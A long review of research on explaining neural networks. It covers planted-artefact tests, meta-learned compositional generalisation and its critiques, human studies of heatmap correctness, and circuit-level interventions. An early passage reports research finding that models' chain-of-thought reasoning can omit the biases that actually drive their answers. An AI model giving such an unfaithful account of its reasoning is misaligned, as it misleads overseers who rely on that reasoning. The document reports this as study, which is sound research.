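A planted cause is usually one simple tag, pattern or sentence, strong enough to decide the answer alone. Natural shortcuts can be faint, spread over the whole picture or mixed with legitimate evidence. Attribution methods did worse on faint watermarks and blurred backgrounds than on conspicuous tags, so their results on those tags probably overstate how well they would find natural shortcuts. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real applications.

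Failing a test of this kind is stronger evidence of how a method will perform in other settings than passing one. There is little reason to trust a method with a subtle artefact if it misses a conspicuous one that the network certainly uses, whereas finding the conspicuous one shows only that the method can pass an easy test. The main exception is a failure caused by the design of the test, for example when the ground truth records something other than what the method is meant to measure.

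There is direct evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used naturally worded prompts and found models with systematic biases that their reasoning did not mention, as well as reasoning that reached an answer through clearly illogical steps. Models trained to reason did better than others but still had both faults. The percentages from hint tests do not apply to ordinary prompts, however, because they change with the wording of the hint and the choice of judge.

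To narrow the gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test an explanation method before using it on a real model. They would plant an artefact in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and check that the method finds it. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and a faint mark of the kind its scanners might leave. The result would apply to that kind of picture, network and artefact, so it would be much more relevant to the hospital's problem than a published ranking based on cartoon birds.

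## Experiments with people

Researchers usually mark a network's answers against a set of rules and score explanations by computer. In doing so, they assume that people would follow the rules themselves and that a more accurate explanation is more useful to people. Experiments with people have tested both assumptions.

### An invented language for people and a network

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave 25 people and a transformer the same test in an invented language. Each sentence stands for a row of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue, while three other words act on the words around them.

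| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep: red red red |
| blicket | puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | wif blicket dax: green red green |
| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug: blue red |

Nobody told the participants these rules. They saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and had to work out the colours for ten new sentences. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the part before "kiki" gives green red green and the part after it gives blue, so the answer is blue green red green.

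Lake and Baroni first trained the transformer on 100,000 small tasks, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. A program generated a new language for each task, with four colour words and three function words. The network received the examples and a new sentence as one long input and had to produce the circles. Memorising a word's meaning did not help, because the meaning changed in the next task. Lake and Baroni kept the test language out of the training tasks and did not change the network's weights during the test.

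The network was also trained to make the kinds of mistakes people make. In 20% of cases, the training answer imitated an error, either by giving one circle for each word or by mixing up what a function word applied to. The table compares people's answers with answers sampled from the network.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
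| Share of errors with one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" sentences that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

In the best of ten training runs, the network got everything right when it gave its single most probable answer. A transformer of the same design without the practice, trained only on the 14 examples, got none of the new sentences right in any of its ten runs.

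The similar errors are weaker evidence that the network resembles people, because its training included both kinds of error at roughly the human rate. Lake and Baroni also calculated the probability each model gave to people's answers. The network did better than a version trained only on correct answers, but a rule-based program with the language's rules built in, which made the same kinds of error, did as well as the network. These data therefore can't show whether people work more like the network or the program.

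In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven sentences without any examples. This time, a network trained on some people's guesses predicted the others' much better than the rule-based program did, although the program had no way to learn from the guesses.

### Objections to the comparison

The network practised on tasks that closely resembled its test, whereas people had no such practice. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined the 200 new languages that Lake and Baroni used to check the network during training. In 178 of them, the three function words had a combination of rule forms that also occurred in the practice tasks. A high score on these languages mostly shows that the network can attach new words and colours to familiar structures.

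Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. The method cut the error rate on SCAN's "add jump" split from 99.3% to 0.2%, but its error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that this limit lies very close to the training data. The practice languages had functions with outputs of two to eight circles. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When they trained a new version without any functions that output four circles, it couldn't reliably learn one, even though it had trained on outputs of three and five.

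The network also failed on sentences well within its range, and these failures are more damaging to the claim that it is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test sentences in the language from the human experiment. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. In the examples, one colour appeared only on its own. On one test sentence, the network's accuracy was 62% when that colour was green, but 16% when it was yellow. Someone who had worked out the rules would have no reason to find yellow harder. These failures can't come from imitating human mistakes, because this version of the network had trained only on correct answers.

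Willkomm and colleagues tested the parts of a sentence separately from the whole. They used one function word that reverses the order of its neighbours and another that preserves it, and gave examples of both, alone and together. They then gave their copy of the network sentences with three function words, alternating between the two. When they tested the inner part and the outer step separately, the network got both right in at least 98.8% of cases, but it got the whole sentence right in none of the cases for one alternating pattern and 2.6% for the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already reported several examples in which the network failed to compose reliably.

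Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, defended the general approach before the 2026 criticisms appeared. They argue that ordinary training neither rewards a network for combining known parts in new ways nor gives it much practice at doing so, and that networks could therefore learn to do this better than their failures suggest. They accept that a network that has practised composition on one kind of problem will probably not transfer the skill to a very different kind, and suggest that such transfer may require larger models and more varied practice.

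This is a good reply to the claim that standard networks can't learn to compose at all. It is less convincing for the failures of Willkomm and colleagues' network, which had been trained on both kinds of rule and could answer each part. They argue that training it on the failed combination would only give it one more familiar structure. Further experiments could settle whether broader training would remove such failures or just move them elsewhere.

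Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why human minds are systematic, which even a network that behaved perfectly would not provide. Behaviour alone can't settle this. Researchers have traced a circuit for a single function in a similar small transformer, but nobody has recovered a whole grammar from one.

### Do people meet the standard?

A score of 80.7% would fail a standard of perfect rule-following. It also comes from relatively careful participants. Lake and Baroni excluded five of their 30 recruits for missing questions whose answers were on the screen, and dropped 13% of the remaining data because participants had not reproduced the examples within three attempts.

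Nobody has yet tested people on the sentences that the network got wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, while Willkomm and colleagues say that human performance on their hardest tests is unknown. These failures are good evidence that the network doesn't follow the rules systematically, but without human results they don't refute the claim that it resembles people.

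Other experiments show that the result depends on the task. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and language models a list of relationships among six people, then asked who was meant by phrases such as "the friend of the enemy of Amber". If Amber's enemy is Dana and Dana's friend is Bryan, the phrase refers to Bryan. In another version, the task was to write the phrase's structure as friend(enemy(amber)).

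On phrases with two relationships, like this one, 32 people averaged 77% and five models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 93%. People were better at finding the person (83%) than at writing the formula (71%), while the models were better at writing the formula (95%) than at finding the person (80%). These last two figures for the models include longer phrases that the people did not see. COGS also requires formulas, so it tests a form of composition that people rarely have to produce explicitly.

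People seem to extend a language to new sentence structures, which is especially hard for networks. *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* (Kim and Smolensky, 2024) adapted one of the structural cases in COGS to a language with eight words. Participants watched shapes collide and learned to describe the scenes. In the 20 training examples, the word for "blue" was attached only to the shape that got hit. The test included scenes in which the shape doing the hitting was blue.

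Only 26 of the 68 participants learned the language well enough to reproduce all five repeated training examples, but those 26 used the new structure correctly in 88% of their answers. English may have helped them, since English speakers can put "blue" before any noun. In a second experiment, the word meant "cracked by the collision", which English can't express with an adjective on the subject. Of the 112 participants, 55 learned the language, and those 55 used the new structure in 68% of their answers.

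Counting only successful learners is reasonable here, because researchers also check that a network has learned its training examples before testing it on new ones. The comparison with networks trained from scratch is still uneven, because adults have years of language experience. The expected answer is also not the only defensible one, since the examples don't rule out a language in which only objects can be blue. Wu and colleagues had raised this objection about COGS.

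The order of the examples also affects how well people generalise. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, had people drag a pirate to a screen position given by a coloured shape, with colour determining one coordinate and shape the other. Participants practised on nine of the 25 coloured shapes and were then tested on the rest. Among those who learned the practice positions on a grid, 47 of the 58 who had practised one row and then one column generalised, compared with 36 of the 60 who had practised the same items in random order. One of 58 standard networks generalised when trained on the row-then-column version, and none of 60 did when trained on the random version.

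In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, changing the order of the lessons reduced the share of people's answers that matched the intended rule from 44.7% to 22.6%. The examples fitted more than one rule, so none of the answers was strictly wrong. Order can also affect neural networks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, after practising many tasks, also did better when related items came together.

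People therefore fall well short of perfect scores, and some teaching orders help them much more than others. Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that a person may know the rules and still make mistakes through inattention. Occasional errors by a network should be judged just as leniently, but a chance lapse is a poor explanation when a network gets a sentence wrong under every assignment of words to colours.

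### Three levels of evaluation

Explanations are meant for people, and researchers can involve people in testing them to different degrees. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, and Rogha (2023) uses these levels in *Explain to Decide*, a review of AI-assisted decisions. The examples in the table apply these levels to saliency maps for medical scans.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
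|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts doing the real task | radiologists diagnose patients with and without the maps |
| Human-grounded | people doing a simplified task | volunteers use the maps to predict the model's answers |
| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program removes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in output |

Deletion, ROAR and the randomisation tests belong to the third level, which is by far the most common in machine learning research, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. Tests at this level are useful to people who rely on explanations only if a better score means that those people understand the model better or make better decisions.

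### Does a more correct explanation help people?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve varied randomly and contained one planted feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed help to find the planted one. A heatmap showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

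The experimenters made the heatmap less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the planted feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. Otherwise the heatmaps looked alike. Each person saw one level of correctness throughout. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 new curves without it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the real cause | Average accuracy on new curves | People who could describe the AI's rule |
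|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people were already close to guessing at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by an estimated 6.6 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This is a serious limitation because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

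Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the new curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Of those 23 people, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described something else and two reported no pattern.

People also judged their own understanding poorly, so a misleading heatmap can keep much of its plausibility. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although their predictions were hardly better than guessing in both cases.

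The point at which the heatmaps stopped helping may be specific to this task. A highlight shifted sideways shows mainly one side of the feature, and the falling side of a peak looks much like the falling side of a valley. An explanation that missed a random half of the relevant points might have been less harmful. The AI was simulated and always followed its simple rule. Every group received heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

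### Explanations and misplaced reliance

Predicting an AI's answer is different from knowing when to trust it. People rely on an AI too much when they follow it when it is wrong, and too little when they ignore it when it is right. Rogha gives the example of child protection specialists in some US counties, who use a risk model to help decide which reports to investigate. Accepting a score that is too low can leave a child in danger, and accepting one that is too high can put an innocent family through an investigation.

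The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Baer and colleagues review several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions. In one of the reviewed experiments, deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In another, on architectural styles, such explanations made people do worse both with the AI and when they later worked alone.

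These findings can all be true, because an explanation can help people spot a wrong answer only if it looks different from the explanation of a right one. If a map highlights the meadow when a classifier mistakes an empty field for a cow, a user can see that something is wrong. A map that always highlights a sensible-looking region reassures the user even when the classifier is wrong. Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation illustrates.

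### When explanations conflict

According to Elangovan and Ting, a survey by Krishna and colleagues found that 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. These practitioners had no standard procedure for resolving the conflicts and relied on improvised rules of thumb. Elangovan and Ting do not give the number of respondents, so the percentage is only a rough guide. It also counts anyone who had ever met a conflict, so it doesn't measure how often conflicts occur.

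When explanation methods disagree, people who use a rule of thumb to choose between them may pick the most plausible explanation rather than the most faithful one. If the methods measure different things, there may be no conflict to resolve.

### What people and automatic scores can each detect

Only a study with people can show whether they can use an explanation. Baer and colleagues' fully correct heatmaps would have scored nearly perfectly on any measure of overlap with the planted feature, yet 28 of the 51 people who saw them got fewer than 80% of the new curves right. When asked about the AI's rule, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath. Making explanations more faithful would not solve such problems, which call for better presentation or instruction.

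Earlier studies with real saliency maps also found little connection between automatic scores and human performance. Baer and colleagues describe one in which people learned to predict an image classifier's answers from its maps. Maps with better correctness scores did not clearly help, and on some datasets they were associated with worse predictions. But maps from different methods also differed in how complicated they looked, which could have hidden a benefit of correctness.

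Automatic tests can detect faults that users can't see. For example, guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for trained networks and networks with random weights. A developer therefore has good reason to test faithfulness first and run studies with people only on the explanations that pass.

A faithful explanation of a faulty model is the hardest to evaluate, because it accurately describes reasoning that is wrong for the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to find out whether people notice bad reasoning when a correct explanation reveals it. Their experiment could not test this, because their simulated AI never made a mistake.

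## Interventions inside the network

A network can get new combinations right without having separate internal parts for the things it combines, so its answers alone don't show how it does this. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it would if the mechanism were compositional.

### Probing, ablation and patching

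Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which apply the attention formula with their own queries, keys and values. Most layers also contain a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). These components add their outputs to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

Researchers can remove or replace one component's contribution and observe the effect on later parts of the network. The components and their connections form a graph, and a circuit is a part of that graph thought to carry out a particular behaviour.

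A probe can show that the internal vectors contain a fact, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence, but not that the network uses it.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on that component. If accuracy stays the same, another component may be doing the same job. The reverse test ablates everything except one component, so it can miss components that work only in combination.

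Activation patching records a component's output on one input and substitutes it for that component's output on another. Suppose a classifier labels one photograph "cow" and a second "sheep". If substituting a component's output from the second photograph changes the first label to "sheep", that component carries information about the animal. Path patching limits the substitution to one route through the network, to measure how one component affects another.

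### A circuit that applies a function

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, used these methods on a small transformer. The network receives a question together with examples that give the meaning of its symbols:

- Question: B S A
- Examples: A = red, B = blue, D = pink, A S D = pink red

The last example shows that S gives the colour of the symbol after it and then the colour of the symbol before it, so the answer is "red blue". The meanings of the symbols and functions change from one problem to the next. The network has two encoder layers, which process the question and examples, and two decoder layers, which produce the colours. Tang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 problems, and it answered 98% of 2,000 new problems correctly. The test problems shared some single assignments with the training problems, such as A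 = red, but never a whole set of assignments.

Tracing the computation backwards from the output showed that the network keeps track of positions. In the example "A S D = pink red", pink comes from the third item on the left and red from the first. The first colour of the answer must therefore come from the third item in the question, which is A. The table shows which heads do this.

| Heads | What they do | In this problem |
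|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | copy each symbol's position in the question to the same symbol in the examples | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| Primitive-pairing | copy that position from the symbol to its colour | red gets 3, blue gets 1 |
| Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval | give each colour in the function's example the positions of its symbol and of S | pink is linked to item 3, red to item 1 |
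| Right-hand-side scanner | pass these item numbers to the decoder in order | 3, then 1 |
| Output | find the colour whose position in the question matches, and write it | red, then blue |

The last match takes place inside the attention formula, where the output head's query contains the position that the function calls for and each key contains the position of a colour's symbol in the question. Because the match depends on positions and not on particular colours, the same circuit works for assignments the network has never seen.

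Ablations supported this account. When Tang and colleagues ablated the question-broadcast head and another head with a similar function, the primitive-pairing head lost the information about positions in the question. When they ablated every encoder head except the two retrieval heads, the item numbers still reached the output head's queries, but ablating either retrieval head disrupted those numbers.

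In the strongest test, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B in the question-broadcast head and left the output head's queries unchanged. The output head's attention then moved from red to blue, as expected from their account. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this change.

However, the edit gave only partial control over the colours the network wrote, because several heads share each job. The algorithm described for this circuit also applies one function at a time, so it doesn't show how a network would combine several. Willkomm and colleagues' similar network failed on sentences with three function words.

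### One adder for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, describe a small transformer that reuses one component for two kinds of problem. It receives assignments and a sum, such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", and must give the answer modulo 59, so the numbers start again at 0 after 58. Training left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, whether written directly or as the values of variables. Some variables also never appeared in certain positions in the sum. The network still scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the missing positions.

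The network's attention heads look up the values of any variables, and the MLP in the last layer does the addition. The vector entering the MLP was nearly the same for "3 + 4" as for "b + 4" with b = 3. Probes could decode the answer from the vectors after the MLP but not from those before it. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adder and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94% of the time.

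This is good evidence of a compositional mechanism, because the network uses the same adder however the numbers are supplied. But it handled all the sums of two variables only when its training included roughly one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers, and it learned addition in general only when trained on about a quarter of all the number pairs. The detailed analysis also covers only one trained network.

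### Pairing each item with its role

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for compositional representations in language models, using Smolensky's tensor products. Their hypothesis is that a network represents a structure by pairing each item, or filler, with its role:

vector ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. For "cats chase dogs", the formula becomes

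W(f_cats ⊗ r_subject + f_chase ⊗ r_verb + f_dogs ⊗ r_object) + b

Suppose the filler vectors are (1, 2) for "cats", (5, 0) for "chase" and (3, 1) for "dogs", and the role vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Before W and b are applied, each word's numbers then occupy a separate column:

| Sentence | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |

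Adding the word vectors would give (9, 3) for both sentences and lose the difference in meaning. Real networks rarely have such tidy roles, but W can mix the columns without destroying the structure.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the fillers, roles, W and b to a network's own vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right output. For ten small networks that reversed lists of letters, this worked at least 99.98% of the time when a letter's role was its position counted from both ends. Giving every letter the same role worked very badly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

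The results suggest that the formula does not fit well merely because it has many adjustable numbers. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than roles based on its position counted from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles.

The main test on a language model used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer, leaving only the fixed instructions and formatting unchanged. Average accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each word's vector had to represent the earlier words as well as the word itself.

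Because the formula adds together the vectors for the parts of a structure, it also lets one edit a single part. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", one subtracts the vector for "polite" in its old role and adds the vector for "polite" in its new one. The model should then respond as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked 98% of the time for changes of tense, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

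Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors as when they also edited the vectors of other words. Changing a word's role worked much less well when they edited only that word's vectors. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at one position but spread information about sentence structure over many positions.

The formula might still treat "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated units. To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairings of word and role, then tested it on those pairings. For instance, they might leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The formula did clearly better than their baseline for nearly all the networks and tasks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The networks therefore represent words and roles systematically, at least for combinations like those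 in their own training.

These are strong results, but they don't explain how a network produces the vectors. The experimenters also had to propose the roles, and a successful formula may include distinctions that the network doesn't use. For example, roles based on position from both ends can fit a network that uses only position from the left.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks closely approximate symbol systems but are never exact ones, a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. The 90.3% success rate is ambiguous evidence for this, since edits could also fail because the formula fits imperfectly. Another experiment supports the conclusion better. A separate decoder, trained only on GPT-OSS's own vectors, learned to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for its full stop. On complicated sentences, it was 71% accurate with vectors from the model's middle layer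 and 96% accurate with the formula's versions of them, so it seems to have relied on a structure that the formula reproduces more cleanly.

### Compositional representations without generalisation

If networks represent words and roles separately, their poor results on tests like COGS are puzzling. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might build compositional representations only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never occurred in training, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, even if the vectors for the other words were perfectly compositional.

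They offer this as a possibility and leave others to test it on more complex networks. Uselis and colleagues' image networks fit the idea fairly well, since they developed additive representations only after training on most of the combinations. In Exoo and colleagues' adder, a compositional mechanism did lead to generalisation, but the new problems passed through a component that already worked for all numbers.

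McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations from their formula but not from the networks, so their experiment can't show what a network would do with a combination absent from its training. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) studied that situation in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to produce logical forms. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the tests, such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

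Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that performed better, by learning which weights to switch off while leaving the others unchanged.

| Task | New position | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical forms | indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical forms | subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

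A network's answers can therefore understate what its weights could do. But the search used examples of the new sentences, so choosing which weights to keep was a kind of training on them. Kumon and Yanaka reply that this search method is known to learn little of a task by itself. Running the search on networks with random weights would help check this.

Kumon and Yanaka next tested whether the subnetworks used syntax. They used LEACE, a method that changes the internal vectors so that no linear classifier can read a chosen concept from them, while otherwise altering them as little as possible. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero. But when only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects was removed, the subnetworks still got some sentences with such phrases right. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks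 partly use a method that isn't compositional.

This conclusion is plausible but not certain. A compositional network might use one rule for every modified noun and have little need to mark indirect objects separately. Their comparison of the two tasks is also confusing, because they report that removing syntax did less harm for logical forms than for translation, yet conclude that the networks relied on syntax more for logical forms.

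In translation, the part of the method that didn't depend on syntax appeared early in training, while the part that did kept improving for much longer. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that accuracy on new combinations can rise long after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Adding training sentences in which relative clauses modified indirect objects raised the whole network's accuracy by about 40%, but most of the gain disappeared when Kumon and Yanaka removed the relevant syntax. The more varied examples had apparently led the network to use syntax more.

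### When behaviour and representations disagree

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared language models' answers with what probes can read inside the models. They tested 12 models from four families on three sets of inferences. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, and a turncoat is not a coat.

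Answer scores varied greatly between related models. On one set, LLaMA 2 7B scored 78.0 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.0. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. But probes on the internal vectors did better than chance for every model and layer tested. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information, but that their answers don't always reflect it.

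Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on the same set, and several scored exactly 33.33 on another. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 33.33 on this measure when the two possible answers are equally common. Some of the models may therefore have given the same answer regardless of the question. If so, a change in score could reflect a different default answer rather than a change in the knowledge stored in the model.

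The probe evidence is also limited, because a probe can beat chance by learning from the individual words. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the models use the information the probes detect, and suggest activation patching as a next step.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions can show that a circuit works, but another circuit may work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to check every possibility. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". To explain the network, one has to identify which method it uses and where each step takes place.

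Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so even this causal test, which is stricter than comparing ordinary outputs, did not distinguish between them.

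The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. For the search that began with circuits, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a search through every circuit counts many that differ by only a connection or two.

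Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, avoided that problem by searching for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and sentences such as "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Bob gave the bill to", where the next word should be "Ann". They found two circuits that always ranked the right name above the wrong one, even with every other connection set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the network's total, and shared only 96. In another search, they found a circuit with three connections, but for each of the three there were also good circuits that did not include it.

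Chen and colleagues think the network normally contains many such mechanisms at once. They still regard each circuit as a real finding, but as only one of the network's ways of doing the task.

The reported figures leave some doubt about which circuits the intact network uses. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though the remaining network kept 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit therefore works alone but not inside the remaining network, either because it needs the 96 connections it shares with the first or because other components interfere. Running a circuit in isolation shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in the whole network.

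Several explanations can fit the same network, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that they can all be useful if they predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. But finding one compositional circuit that fits is not enough to show that the network computes its answers compositionally, because another circuit that fits might not be compositional.

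### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers often compare circuits to test whether two networks, or two tasks, share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, showed that a technical choice can easily determine the result. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared a normal network with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The overlap between the two lists was 0.67, where 1 means identical.

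However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads for both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A comparison of groups of connections gave 0.16, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

The findings also depend on whether circuits are made of whole components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five language models and found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, were similar across examples of the same task. But they were also similar across tasks, and ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. A claim that a model has "a circuit for" some skill can therefore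 fail because the circuit is not specific to that skill or because it varies between examples.

Some of Sheng and Fu's results bear on compositionality. One of their simple tasks is to prove "p and q" from p and q. A combined task is to prove "(p and q) or r", which requires the same step inside another. They looked for components that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its parts. In one network, removing these components reduced accuracy on the five combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed above 99%. Combining steps therefore seems to require components that the individual steps don't, which could help explain how a network can succeed at every part of a task and still fail at the whole. The evidence is preliminary, since removing smaller, matched sets of components gave results that varied between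 tasks.

A circuit found in one model may also be absent from another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that two circuits can be "the same" in several ways, such as having the same function, appearing at the same stage of training or occupying the same position. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of the Pythia language model, tracking attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads usually emerged after about two billion tokens of training, but their positions varied much more than their timing. A researcher who finds a circuit in one model can reasonably look for the same function in a similar model, but it may be in a different head.

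### Explanations of parts that add up to the whole

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard for explanations. Explanations of a model's parts, when combined in the same way as the parts, must agree with what the whole model does. They worry that the descriptions could each be correct locally but together fail to explain the model's behaviour.

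The standard is stated in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, but its two main requirements are simple. First, an explanation of a part must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. This excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". Second, the shortest explanation that meets the first requirement is best.

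Gauderis and colleagues say that if explanations of the parts meet this requirement, they will also recover the behaviour of the whole. That is certain only if each reconstruction is exact, because small errors can grow as they pass through successive parts. Preferring the shortest explanation may still leave several candidates, since simplicity was not enough to pick out one circuit in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

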